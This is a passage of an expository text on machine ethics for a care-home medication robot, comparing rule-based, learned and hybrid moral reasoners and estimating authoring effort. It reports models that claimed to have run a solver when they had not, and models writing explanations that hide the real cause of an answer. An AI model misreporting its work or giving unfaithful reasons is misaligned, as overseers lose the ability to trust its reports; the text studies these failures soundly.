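A learned model can represent moral matters even if nobody wrote the representation. Guarini's network had no rule about killing, but its hidden units responded to killing in a regular way, and this affected its verdicts. The essay *Rules* goes further and doubts that people store their own moral knowledge as rules. It considers it physically impossible for a living creature to find the relevant rules among a huge number and apply them in real time, and looks to neural networks for a better account. On this view, a learned model may resemble a good nurse more closely than a rule-based program does.

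A representation that nobody can read is of little use to someone who has to approve a robot. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that knowledge learned from labelled examples is inscrutable, so nobody can determine how the system will behave in new situations. Guarini's work shows that this claim is too strong for a small network, since he could inspect 24 hidden units and run tests on 16 kinds of action, motive and consequence. The claim is more plausible for a large language model, which has billions of parameters and accepts any text.

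Researchers have nevertheless made some progress with large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features corresponded to recognisable ideas, including deception and bias, but the researchers cautioned that the set was incomplete. The inner workings of language models are therefore partly readable, but a designer can't yet find the principle behind a verdict the way one can with MedEthEx.

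Finding a representation also wouldn't show that the model uses it. Suppose researchers find activity in a language model that reliably appears when a resident's refusal rests on a false belief. The model might detect the false belief but base its verdict on something else. Guarini's network, similarly, placed a killing near the permissible cases but classified it as impermissible. To test whether the model uses the representation, the researchers would have to suppress that activity and see whether the verdict changes.

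### Wide coverage without proof

Language models are attractive in practice because they can take a situation as people describe it. If Ben says, "Next door reckons those things rot your brain," a model can identify a false belief about a side effect without a class for false beliefs or a relation called `restsOn`. It can also handle the resident who pushes his pill away, if a camera or a carer supplies a description. The robot can be useful before anyone agrees on an ontology, but people still have to supply labels or principles and check the results.

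Wide coverage makes proof much harder. The two curtain rules for the dressing robot depended on only 32 combinations of facts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible sequences of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. A designer can sample the sensible ones and estimate how often the model goes wrong. The estimate is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will never ignore a fully autonomous refusal. A guarantee would require something simpler around the model, such as a checked rule that blocks certain actions.

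Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They warn that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. Whoever writes such a scenario has already picked out the relevant facts. A robot in a care home has to notice for itself that Ben's speech is slurred tonight, and a model that scores well on curated scenarios may not be good at noticing such things. A model may also match the human judgment without having a good reason for it.

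### Explanations that may not give the real cause

When a language model explains its verdict, the explanation is more text from the same model. The explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that actually produced the verdict, but it can be sensible, relevant and well written without being faithful. Because language models readily explain their verdicts, they seem more transparent than Delphi or Guarini's network, whether or not those explanations are faithful.

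Rule-based programs largely avoid this problem, because the rule they cite is the one that produced the answer. The rule may still be bad, or the facts behind it may be wrong, but Dana would know what to dispute.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in language models. They showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasoning for it that didn't mention the pattern. On questions about social bias, models also defended answers that fitted a stereotype without mentioning the stereotype. The experiment shows that a convincing explanation isn't enough to establish why a model gave its answer, but the models tested are now very old, and it doesn't show how often current ones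 do the same.

A designer can check a model's explanations by changing the facts they cite. Suppose the explanation is that the robot should accept Ben's refusal because he understands what the pill is for. The designer can describe the same evening with one change, that Ben thinks the pill is a sweet. If the verdict is still to accept the refusal, and the explanation now cites his independence, his understanding probably had little to do with the first answer. The designer should also change facts that the explanation doesn't mention, such as Ben's sex, his accent or the fact that Dana is busy. If changing one of these reverses the verdict, the explanation has omitted something important.

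The test isn't conclusive. Either of two reasons may have been enough for the model to accept the refusal, so removing one makes no difference. A change in wording can also alter the answer independently of the fact the designer meant to change, so each comparison needs several phrasings. Still, the test is easy to run and doesn't require access to the model's parameters. If the robot's explanations often fail the test, the robot should give Dana the facts it has recorded, including what Ben said, and leave out its account of its reasons.

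## Joining learned models to explicit knowledge

A robot can't apply a rule about respecting informed consent until something determines whether a resident has given it. Rule-based programs can show how they reached a verdict, but most of them need a person to type in the facts. A language model can take in whatever Ben says, but nobody can guarantee what it will conclude. A hybrid system joins a learned model to explicit knowledge in the hope of handling ordinary speech through reasoning steps that people can check.

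### Who supplies the facts

People have usually encoded the inputs by hand, partly because older language programs, such as MoralDM's, weren't good enough. Hand encoding also suited researchers who wanted to study moral reasoning by itself, because a wrong verdict then pointed to a fault in the rules rather than a misread sentence.

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, points out that machine ethics systems assume somebody has already settled hard questions such as whether a soldier is surrendering. A robot with a perfect moral reasoner would still act wrongly if it received the wrong answer.

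Briggs imagines a robot whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. A red tower belongs to somebody else, so the robot refuses an order to knock it down. The operator then steers the robot in front of the tower and orders it to go straight. It drives into the cans because its programmer never told it what driving forward would do to them. The programmer can add a rule for this, but must then also account for a tower hidden behind another and a tower that topples onto its neighbour.

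This is a moral form of the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a program can tell which facts matter to an action without checking all the others. Adding inference rules closes loopholes but gives the robot more consequences to calculate before it moves. The care robot has the same difficulty, because grapefruit on Ben's supper tray matters with some blood-pressure drugs but not with others.

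People can also give a robot false facts. If Briggs's operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is green, a robot that accepts this will knock the tower down. A robot that gives its own sensor data priority can still be deceived by a false claim that the owner has given the tower away. If the robot rejects further claims from anyone who gives a forbidden order, a user who confused two towers can't correct the mistake. Briggs suggests that the robot should say what will happen and check whether the operator still wants it. That would catch honest mistakes, though a good liar could still deceive the robot.

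Language models ease the frame problem because they have learned a great deal about what usually matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models available in early 2025 could pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers.

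The first experiment used published cases, whose writers had already chosen which details to include. Four of the six models beat members of the public at picking out the relevant features. The second used twelve new cases that buried the relevant details among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models did worse than the public on these, and none did significantly better. The models still compared well with the public at attaching reasons to features and at reaching conclusions.

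The gap was modest. Judging by its score, even the weakest model would win about 41% of comparisons with the public's answers. The researchers picked the best human answer for each case but took each model's first answer. This helped the humans in both experiments, so it doesn't explain the reversal. Newer models may well do better, but a designer should still test whether a model notices the grapefruit, as well as whether it reasons sensibly once somebody has mentioned it.

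These gaps are the reason for joining the two kinds of system. Logics can represent beliefs, intentions and causes in detail, but they don't specify how a program should get the facts. Learned models extract patterns from data, but many of them only sort cases into classes and don't reason about what an action would lead to. Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, make a similar argument about cars. They think explicit models handle raw sensor data badly and need constant upkeep, while deep learning is hard to correct or to explain in court after a crash. They propose combining the two and keeping the car's ethical goals explicit. But a hybrid can also combine the faults of its parts, depending largely on what one part passes to the next.

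### From a sentence to a solver

In the most direct design, a language model translates text into logical facts, and a reasoning program called a solver derives the verdict from them. Suppose Ben says he knows what the pill is for but won't take it because it makes him dizzy.

```
Facts from the language model
  refuses(ben, pill)
  understands(ben, purpose(pill))
  reason(ben, dizziness)

Rule written by people
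  IF   refuses(R, P) AND understands(R, purpose(P))
  THEN accept_refusal(R, P)

Verdict from the solver
  accept_refusal(ben, pill)
```

*ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool for exploring arguments that uses a language model to interpret what users write, but not to reason from it. When a user describes a new fact or rule in plain English, the model proposes a formal statement, and a symbolic engine does the reasoning. Fixed templates then turn the formal statements back into English. This is a useful safeguard because users read what the engine received, not the model's own account of it.

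A solver can also check the form of a translation. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a language model extract moral dilemmas from four classic works and write each one as a premise and two duties. The solver Z3 then checked whether the character could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 (84%) passed.

That figure doesn't measure how well the encodings match the books. Suppose the robot has a duty to respect Ben's privacy and a duty to make sure a nurse knows about a serious risk. It can fulfil both if Ben is willing to tell Dana himself. But if the model leaves his willingness out of the premise, the solver will confirm a conflict that isn't in the story.

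De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the dilemmas to train a small model to argue, with the model itself judging which arguments were better. After training, the model changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases when they reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Consistency is easier to check than correctness, both in a model's verdicts and in its translations.

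### Errors in translation and errors in reasoning

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies the ways in which a translation into logic can go wrong. They include dropped negations, swapped arguments, and invented or omitted statements. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) adds that a model may give one relation two names, such as `like` and `likes`, which a solver treats as unrelated. In the care home, these slips might look like this:

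| Slip | What Ben says | What the solver receives |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped negation | "I'm not confused about what it's for." | `confused(ben, purpose(pill))` |
| Swapped arguments | "I warned Dana." | `warned(dana, ben)` |
| Two names | "No." | `refused(ben, pill)`, though the rule uses `refuses` |
| Invented fact | "No." | `causes(missed_dose, stroke)` |
| Omitted fact | "Not until I've eaten." | `refuses(ben, pill)`, with no mention of eating |

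The mismatched name is the least dangerous of the five slips if the designer has planned for an empty result, because the rule doesn't apply. The others can all produce a definite but wrong verdict. Invented facts are a particular worry in ethics because an invented assumption about harm can decide a moral question before the solver starts. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which studies the translation of legal texts, found that models added assumptions about harm, and obligations that continue after an agreement ends, with no basis in the source.

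Reasoning errors arise after the translation. *Know Your Limits* also describes cases in which the solver reached the right answer but language models reasoning without it did not, because they overlooked a constraint that the text only implied. Avoiding such errors is the main benefit of the design. But some models skipped the solver and reported, as though they had run the code, that a claim followed from the text or contradicted it, when running the code showed neither. A designer can prevent this by having the robot take its verdict directly from the solver's output rather than from the model's report of it.

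A designer has to measure the parts separately to find out which one needs work. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows the usual practice of reporting the share of translations that run, then the share of those that give the correct answer. If 90 out of 100 translations run and 72 of those give the correct answer, the two figures are 90% and 80%. Correcting the syntax might raise the first figure without improving the second.

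Even the second figure can overstate the translator's accuracy, since a wrong fact may lead to the right verdict. The robot might notify Dana because of an invented stroke risk when the real reason was the rumour about Ben's memory. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of the facts with the original words. Benchmarks that come with worked encodings make this easier. *DeonticBench* (2026) pairs cases about tax, airline policies, housing and immigration with programs in the logic language Prolog. In four of its five sets of cases, the hard cases need longer programs on average, which gives a translator more chances to make mistakes.

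### One wrong fact in the care home

One evening Ben refuses his pill and says, "I told Dana I could skip it tonight." Dana hasn't agreed to this. The home's rules require the robot to notify a nurse when a resident refuses a dose, unless a nurse has already told the resident he may skip it.

```
r1: refuses(R, P)                                     => notify_nurse(R, P)
r2: refuses(R, P), nurse(N), told(N, R, may_skip(P))  => do_not_notify(R, P)
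r2 beats r1

Known facts:           nurse(dana), refuses(ben, pill)
Correct translation:   told(ben, dana, may_skip(pill))
Model's translation:   told(dana, ben, may_skip(pill))
```

With the correct translation, the solver couldn't apply `r2`, because Ben isn't a nurse. It would apply `r1`, and the robot would notify Dana. But the model has swapped the two people, so the solver sets N to Dana and R to Ben and applies `r2`, which overrides `r1`, and the robot says nothing.

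Each step after the translation is valid. A model checker would confirm that the robot obeys its rules, and a check against an ontology would find no error, because nurses do sometimes tell residents that they may skip a dose. The explanation would also be faithful, since the robot did keep quiet because of the translated statement that Dana had given permission. Dana would see at once that the statement was false, but the verdict stops the robot from sending the message that would have shown it to her.

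The robot could read the fact back to Ben before acting on it, by asking whether Dana had said he could skip the pill. A stronger safeguard would be to store the fact as something Ben said, and to require an entry in the nurses' log before any permission can cancel a notification. That would also work if the translation were right but Ben were lying, which is the trick Briggs's operator plays with the red tower. The drawback is that Dana will get some messages about doses she has already excused but forgotten to record.

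### Outvoting a learned judge

In the hybrid version of Delphi, the learned model makes the first judgment and explicit rules are used to correct it. Jiang and colleagues built this version because Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make, such as giving a neutral verdict on genocide for the greater good.

The program first splits an event into parts, so "shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child". A language model, GPT-3, writes paraphrases of the event, and the program discards those that change its meaning. Another model, COMET, lists what the event commonly implies, for instance that somebody kills a bear and wants to protect someone.

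Delphi then judges the original event, the paraphrases and the parts. The program also counts morally important terms in COMET's output and applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not to kill and not to cause pain. Each judgment is positive, neutral or negative. The program links conflicting pairs of judgments and looks for the set of judgments with the highest score. To calculate the score, it adds the weights of the judgments it keeps, plus a point for each conflicting pair from which it drops at least one judgment.

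A simplified version of the genocide example shows the effect. Suppose the first judgment below conflicts with each of the other four.

| What the judgment is about | Source | Judgment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original event | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| A paraphrase | Delphi | Negative | 3 |
| "Mass genocide" by itself | Delphi | Negative | 1 |
| The whole event | Rule against killing | Negative | 1 |
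| "Mass genocide" by itself | Rule against killing | Negative | 1 |

Keeping all five judgments gives a score of 9. Dropping the first gives 10, which is 6 for the weights of the remaining judgments plus 4 for the resolved conflicts. The program therefore drops the first judgment. Most of the remaining judgments are negative, and so is the verdict. A person can see from the table which judgment the program rejected.

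Each rule here counts toward the verdict, but none can rule out a verdict on its own. Dropping Delphi's judgment of the original event carries a three-point penalty, so a single rule against killing can't remove it. Guaranteeing that the rule prevails would require making it absolute, but it would then also condemn the parent who shoots the bear. The rule also depends on the learned part of the system, because if COMET doesn't list a killing, the program has none to count.

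The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on morally charged questions that had been difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary test questions. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid gives more correct answers overall only when over a third of the questions are difficult ones, which is unlikely in everyday use. The hybrid may still be worth using, because approving of genocide is a much worse mistake than misjudging table manners, yet both count equally toward accuracy.

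Jiang and colleagues also tried to correct Delphi without any rules. They took about 78,000 questions from users of the public website, many of them about gender, race and other identities, had people correct the wrong answers, and trained the model again. To measure bias, they asked both models whether 213 groups of people have 38 human rights. The answers denied a right in 1.3% of the prompts before retraining and 0.7% after. Choosing examples this way applies a principle more loosely than writing it down and leaves nothing for a user to inspect, but it needs no parsing, paraphrases or list of terms.

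### Adding features to the text

Some hybrids give a learned classifier a few hand-chosen features along with the text, and use no rules. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measures what such features add. Its features include how severe a consequence is, how long it lasts, what the person intended, and which principles the action upholds or violates. These features closely resemble the classes in the ApplE ontology, which Aijaz had helped to build.

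The benchmark has 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 ethical theories, among them act utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care. Most are first-person stories from online forums, and the language model DeepSeek wrote more for theories that had too few. Sentence models convert each story into 1,920 numbers. DeepSeek also scores how well consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics each fit the case, with the three scores adding up to 1. A combination of standard classifiers then uses the numbers and scores to assign the case to one of the 15 theories.

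| What the classifier receives | Correct |
|---|---|
| Text, context features and theory scores | 88.89% |
| Text and context features | 85.56% |
| Text and theory scores | 81.11% |
| Text only | 77.78% |

The features clearly help the classifier name the theory that a case fits, but this task doesn't include determining whether anyone acted rightly. Correctly labelling Ben's case "ethics of care" would not settle whether the robot should notify Dana.

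The differences may also come from only a few cases. The four percentages match 80, 77, 73 and 70 correct answers out of 90, a fifth of the benchmark. If the test set was that size, the context features account for seven more correct answers and the theory scores account for three more.

Some of the inputs could also reveal the label. The theory scores directly estimate which family of theories a case belongs to, so the classifier only has to choose among the five theories in that family. DeepSeek produced these scores and also wrote some of the cases, from prompts that explained the theory each case should illustrate. It may have put obvious clues in the text and then used them when it scored the case. The context features are less direct, but the benchmark groups them by theory, with consequences under consequentialism, intention under virtue ethics, and principles under deontology. If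 whoever filled them in knew the label, a case labelled Kantian might have received a fuller list of principles.

The text alone may also contain clues. The classifier's 78% accuracy across 15 theories is remarkable, since guessing would get about 7%. It never confused divine command theory with anything else, perhaps because those stories mention God. A more convincing test would use only stories written by people, with features filled in by someone who had read the story but not the label. It would also ask the system to predict a verdict. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is small and artificially balanced, and that the machine-made scores may be biased.

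### Probabilities within limits set by experts

When Ben refuses without giving a reason, an ontology can't classify his refusal as sound or mistaken, but a model trained on the home's records can estimate how likely each is. Suppose 30 out of 100 unexplained refusals rested on a false belief, and staying silent about a mistaken refusal is five times as bad as bothering Dana about a sound one. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 if the robot stays silent and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if it notifies her, so it should notify her. It should stay silent only if the chance of a false belief is below one in six.

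Such calculations get harder as the number of facts grows, because a complete table needs a probability for every combination of them. Tractable probabilistic models avoid the table by storing the probabilities as a network of additions and multiplications, with each repeated part stored only once. A program can answer many kinds of question by working through the network once, which is fast as long as the network stays small.

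Some of these models also let experts set limits before any learning. If a nurse specifies that nobody can both swallow and refuse the same pill, that combination gets a probability of zero, even if it appears in the records through a careless entry. An expert can also require two things to be independent, such as a resident's accent and whether the robot notifies a nurse. Without such limits, a model trained on past decisions will tend to copy any prejudice in them.

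Lewis Hammond and Vaishak Belle applied the idea to moral blame. In their system, an expert supplies the causal structure, meaning which facts and actions affect which outcomes. The program learns from data how probable the outcomes are and how much people mind each one. It then calculates blame using a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent is more to blame for a bad outcome the more its action raised the probability of that outcome compared with an alternative, and less to blame if the alternative would have required a large sacrifice. The robot would be to blame for a stroke if staying silent had made the stroke much more likely and messaging Dana would have required almost no sacrifice. In Hammond and Belle's experiments, the learned values closely matched people's preferences after training on very little data.

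This division of labour is sensible because nurses usually know that a missed dose can raise blood pressure but not by how much. Records can supply the number, though they are poor evidence of what caused what. However, the models mostly handle plain yes-or-no facts, so they can't easily represent what Ben thinks Dana believes.

Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a more general framework. It gives a probability to each contextual fact, and then to each ethical objective given that fact. The value of an action is

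sum over all facts and objectives of P(fact) × P(objective given fact) × utility of the action.

This would let a robot give more weight to avoiding harm as the evidence of danger grows. But the probabilities of the facts have to add up to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one of the facts is true. Two of the facts given as examples, that a patient is in critical condition and that a patient has a history of heart disease, can both be true of the same person. A working version would need probabilities for combinations of facts, which the tractable models provide.

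Experts also have to decide which facts to include in a model before it can learn about them. If the nurse who draws the causal structure leaves out grapefruit, the program can't learn that grapefruit affects Ben's pill, no matter how many suppers the records describe.

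## Estimating the authoring work and keeping the knowledge current

Adding grapefruit to the care robot's knowledge takes more work than writing the new statements, and the extra work is easy to leave out of a budget. Someone has to choose the concept, which could be grapefruit itself or any food that interferes with a drug. An engineer then links it to the drugs it affects and checks that the new statements don't contradict the rest of the file. Someone also has to go back through the old cases, which may not include what the residents had eaten. If the pharmacist and Dana disagree about whether one slice matters, they have to settle it. When new guidance changes the list of affected drugs, people have to repeat much of this work.

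### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies built expert systems, programs that gave advice in a narrow field by applying rules taken from specialists. Getting the rules out of the specialists often took longer than programming the system, a problem that became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

Part of the difficulty is that experts can't easily state what they know. Dana may see at once which refusals will pass by bedtime but be unable to explain how. *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024) reviews several indirect methods for drawing out such knowledge. In one, the repertory grid, the expert compares cases, names what makes them alike or different, and rates every case on those features. In another, the expert judges how similar each pair of cases is, which takes 45 comparisons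 for ten cases and 1,225 for fifty.

Cyc is the largest attempt to overcome the bottleneck by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense. MoralDM later drew its background knowledge from a version of Cyc. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and about a million handwritten axioms, from which the program had inferred millions more. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the eventual totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million.

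At 2,000 working hours a year, the 1995 figures come to 12 minutes per handwritten axiom, and the later figures to 8 minutes and nearly $7 per assertion. The two totals may not count the same things, so the difference means little. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, which should have greatly reduced the time and money needed for each new statement, but according to Liu that breakthrough never came.

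The early forecasts were also far too low. The IT History Society reports that in 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work, although other accounts of the same forecast give 1,000 person-years. Cyc ended up with 120 assertions for every rule he had forecast.

General knowledge didn't remove the need to interview experts either. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes the company behind Cyc interviewing specialists and reading a client's documents for each new application. In one example, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Someone had to think of that rule before Cyc could use it, and the rule has exceptions.

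Cyc's total is a poor guide to the authoring work for a care robot, which needs knowledge about matters such as refused pills rather than all of human life. The time per statement is a better guide. At 10 minutes each, 500 statements would take about 83 hours. Moral statements will probably take longer, since people are more likely to disagree about what counts as an informed refusal than about who knows whom.

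### Effort in machine ethics

Machine ethics projects have limited the authoring work mainly by staying small. MedEthEx learned its principle from four verdicts, and GenEth's principle for driving came from six cases. Anderson and Anderson begin with cases on which people generally agree, so they don't have to settle disputes. A care home can begin the same way, but its nurses will still disagree about some refusals and would most like help with those.

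Larger case collections have usually described each case in less detail. *A Case-Based Approach to Intelligent Information Retrieval*, from the 1990s, notes that few case-based systems of the time held more than 1,000 cases, and that those with thousands or tens of thousands used simple representations. The legal programs its authors built reasoned in depth and needed detailed cases.

Detail that takes work to enter doesn't always improve the result. SIROCCO helped people without training in logic to encode written cases, including the order of events. In *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, McLaren and Ashley (2011) tested whether this order helped the program retrieve relevant norms and cases, and found that it did not. The order may still matter to the person judging the case, but a designer who only wants to find similar refusals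 should test a new field on a few dozen cases before asking nurses to fill it in for hundreds.

An alternative is to ask people about their general moral outlook and let the program work out the rest. Seakgwa tried this for Genet, a design by Rautenbach and Keet that lets users choose the moral theory their machine follows. (It is unrelated to GenEth, despite the name.) Most users can't say whether they are utilitarians or deontologists, so Seakgwa built three tools to find out:

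- 34 questions from published psychological scales
- short scenarios about values such as care and loyalty
- thought experiments in which the user picks a principle to apply

Forty people started, but only 20 passed the attention checks and finished the follow-up survey. They found all three tools acceptably easy to use, but the tools did poorly at identifying people's theories. The theory a tool assigned to someone mostly failed to predict how that person answered new dilemmas or whether they agreed with a plain description of the theory.

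The study had three to nine people per tool, so it could reliably detect only very strong correlations and can't rule out that the tools work moderately well. Seakgwa also suspects that most people have no single moral theory to find, and larger psychological studies support this. If that is right, Dana's time is better spent judging particular refusals than explaining her philosophy. Questionnaires also take work to maintain, since adding or removing a question means testing the whole scale again.

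### The cost of labels and prose

Learned models need people's time too. Delphi's training data contained 1.7 million judgments. Assuming each took ten seconds, the labelling alone would have taken about 4,700 hours, or well over two person-years. That is far less work than Cyc required, and crowd workers need less training than logicians. This estimate excludes the time people spent writing the situations and later correcting answers to questions from Delphi's public website.

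Resolving disagreements can take longer than labelling. Suppose three nurses each label 1,000 refusals, spending a minute on each, and disagree on 150 of them. The labelling takes 50 hours in total. If all three discuss each disputed refusal for ten minutes, that takes another 75 hours. The designer could drop the disputed cases, just as the ETHICS dataset excludes examples on which workers disagreed too often, but then the robot learns nothing about the hardest refusals. Taking a majority vote adds no discussion time either and keeps those cases, but the final labels don't show that one of the three nurses disagreed.

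A labelled dataset also needs further examples to test the classifiers trained on it. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) built a contrast set for the Moral Stories dataset, made up of altered versions of existing examples. Classifiers trained on the original stories did substantially worse on the altered ones. A team that stopped collecting labels once its model scored well on the original data would have missed this drop in performance.

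Principles in prose take the least work to write. Dana could draft a page about refusals in an afternoon, and no engineer would have to translate it. Maintaining the page is harder, because changing "serious risk" to "significant risk" might alter the model's answer in almost any refusal case. A program can list the conclusions that depend on an edited formal rule, but after an edit to prose, someone has to rerun a set of test cases and read the answers. The team will probably have to write most of those cases itself. *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* (University of Manchester, 2026) reports that most machine ethics systems have been tried on only one or two simple problems, and that the correct answer is often unclear.

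### Drafts by language models

Language models can now do much of the writing. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2025) asked models to draft ontologies from user stories and competency questions. Their dataset had 100 questions from ten ontologies. One method gave the model one question at a time, without showing it what it had already written, and merged the results at the end. The other, Ontogenia, also supplied standard design patterns and had the model review and build on its previous output.

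When GPT-4 handled each question separately, the simpler method covered 91% of them and Ontogenia 84%. A question counted as covered if the draft contained everything needed to write a query for it, even if its design was clumsy.

The team then tested three projects, about a theatre, music and a hospital, with 15 questions each. Every combination of model and method covered more questions than master's students new to ontology design did. The best combination was Ontogenia with OpenAI's o1-preview. Two experienced engineers marked its drafts as they would a student's work and judged 96% of the music questions and all of the theatre and hospital questions adequately modelled.

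The drafts still needed correcting. In the best combination's drafts, 29% to 55% of the relations between things were superfluous, meaning that no test query used them. Models also produced near-duplicates such as `employedSince` and `employmentStartDate`. Two nurses may pick different ones, as with `false_belief` and `misinformed`.

All the drafts contained mistakes about domains and ranges, the kinds of thing that a relation can start from and lead to. Merging drafts written for separate questions makes it especially likely that a relation will end up with more than one domain or range. For example, a draft about which residents refused a pill might restrict "refuses" to residents, while another about which nurses refused a shift might restrict it to nurses. OWL applies both restrictions, so a reasoner concludes that anyone who refuses anything is both a resident and a nurse. An automatic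 scan found 23 such cases in GPT-4's merged drafts for the three projects, but only one in o1-preview's.

Lippolis and colleagues say that such drafts considerably reduce the time and effort of getting started. That is plausible, but they didn't time anyone. They also lacked the time and resources to run the full evaluation on all the output, and concluded that automatic measures weren't enough without careful manual checks. Even the two experts differed on some questions, with an agreement of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

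Language models are less useful for deciding what an ontology should cover. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025) compares questions written by engineers, generated from patterns and written by language models. The engineers' questions were the most suitable and easier to read, and only they captured requirements that the source text implied but didn't state. The models' questions were relevant but more complex, and overlapped little with the engineers' questions or with one another's. Because different models produce different questions, a designer could ask several and have Dana strike out the questions that don't matter.

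Checking a draft against a reference ontology isn't a complete solution either. *CQ4OE* (2026) points out that reference ontologies often don't match their own competency questions closely. Its benchmark therefore links each question to the terms and axioms it requires. The axiom part covers 118 questions from six ontologies.

These studies suggest that language models shift the bottleneck from writing to checking. The models that Lippolis and colleagues tested are very old, and current ones should make fewer formal mistakes. But better drafting won't settle whether Ben's daughter may refuse a pill on his behalf. A model can set out the options, while the home has to choose one and take responsibility for that choice.

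### When the rules change

Moral knowledge can go out of date. SIROCCO and ProEthica use the opinions of an engineering society, the NSPE, whose ethics board has issued more than 650 since 1954. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that the opinions from before 1980 are included only for historical purposes and may no longer be valid, because the society's code and the law have changed.

A program that compares only facts would still retrieve a 1963 opinion if the facts matched. To prevent this, an encoder can record the date of each case and the provisions behind its verdict. When the society changes a provision, a query can then list the cases that need review. SIROCCO's links between principles and facts need to be recorded and reviewed in the same way, since an old link may reflect wording that the code no longer contains.

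When a policy changes, the designer of a learned model can find and relabel the affected training examples if someone recorded which policy each label followed. The model then needs further training and testing, because old verdicts may still influence its answers. A model that reads the home's policy each time it answers is easier to update, but the designer still has to check that it follows the new version.

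Changes in practice are harder to catch than changes in the code, because nobody announces them. Nurses may gradually start accepting refusals they would once have challenged. If the robot logs each time a nurse overrules it, repeated overrides involving the same rule are a good reason to review it.

### An estimate for a small project

Suppose the home wants an ontology and a case library for refused medicines. The figures in this estimate are invented and include the hours of everyone involved.

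| | Number in first year | Hours each, by hand | Hours each, with model drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 40 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Case | 150 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Revision | 6 | 20 | 15 |
| **Total hours** | | **430** | **330** |

Each concept takes an hour of discussion between a nurse and an engineer, which is two person-hours, plus an hour of writing and an hour of checking. Having a model write the draft saves the hour of writing but adds half an hour of checking, partly to remove superfluous relations.

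For each case, two people each spend 20 minutes encoding the record separately, then 10 minutes together settling their differences. If they are given a draft encoding, each spends 10 minutes checking it against the record instead of encoding the record themselves. This saves time but makes their agreement less informative, since both may accept the same mistake in the draft. The designer could have people encode every tenth case without a draft to see how often that happens.

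A revision takes 20 hours: four to agree on it, two to write it, ten to re-encode 30 affected cases and four to review the verdicts that change. Drafts halve the re-encoding time.

In each later year, 50 new cases and six revisions would take another 170 hours by hand. Over five years, the project would need 1,110 hours, only 160 of them for the original concepts, so a budget that covered just the ontology would leave out most of the work.

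The total depends heavily on how long a case takes to encode. If each person needs 40 minutes per case instead of 20, the first year's work by hand rises from 430 hours to 590. Two nurses could time themselves encoding ten old refusals before the home commits to encoding the other 140.

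## Testing for brittleness and comparing the approaches

After a year's work, the home's robot would have 40 concepts and 150 cases, all about refusals someone had already seen or imagined. The next refusal may be slightly different. A system is brittle if it fails sharply on inputs slightly outside what people built or trained it for. Explicit and learned systems are both brittle, but different changes break them.

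Suppose a doctor switches Ben from a pill to a skin patch, and Ben peels it off at bedtime. The ontology has no concept for removing a patch, so no rule applies and the robot has no answer. If the robot reports the gap, Dana can at least see that something is missing.

A wrong answer is harder to notice. On Tuesday, Dana tells Ben he may skip that evening's dose. The rules let a nurse's permission cancel a notification, but permissions have no end date. When Ben refuses again on Wednesday, the program finds Tuesday's permission and the robot doesn't report the refusal. A misfiled fact can cause the same failure. If someone enters Ben's blood-pressure pill as a `Supplement`, and the robot accepts every refusal of a supplement, it will ignore each dose he misses until somebody corrects the entry. In both cases the reasoning is valid, and a formal proof that the robot obeys its rules would still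 hold. More rules would fix these faults, but not exceptions nobody has foreseen.

A language model would probably handle the patch, because plenty of text describes people taking patches off. But its verdict may change when nothing important has changed. If the report says Ben "declined" his pill, the model might accept his decision, and if the report says he "wouldn't cooperate", it might notify Dana. Most measurements of brittleness concern learned systems, partly because anyone can reword a sentence and run the model again.

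### Small changes to moral stories

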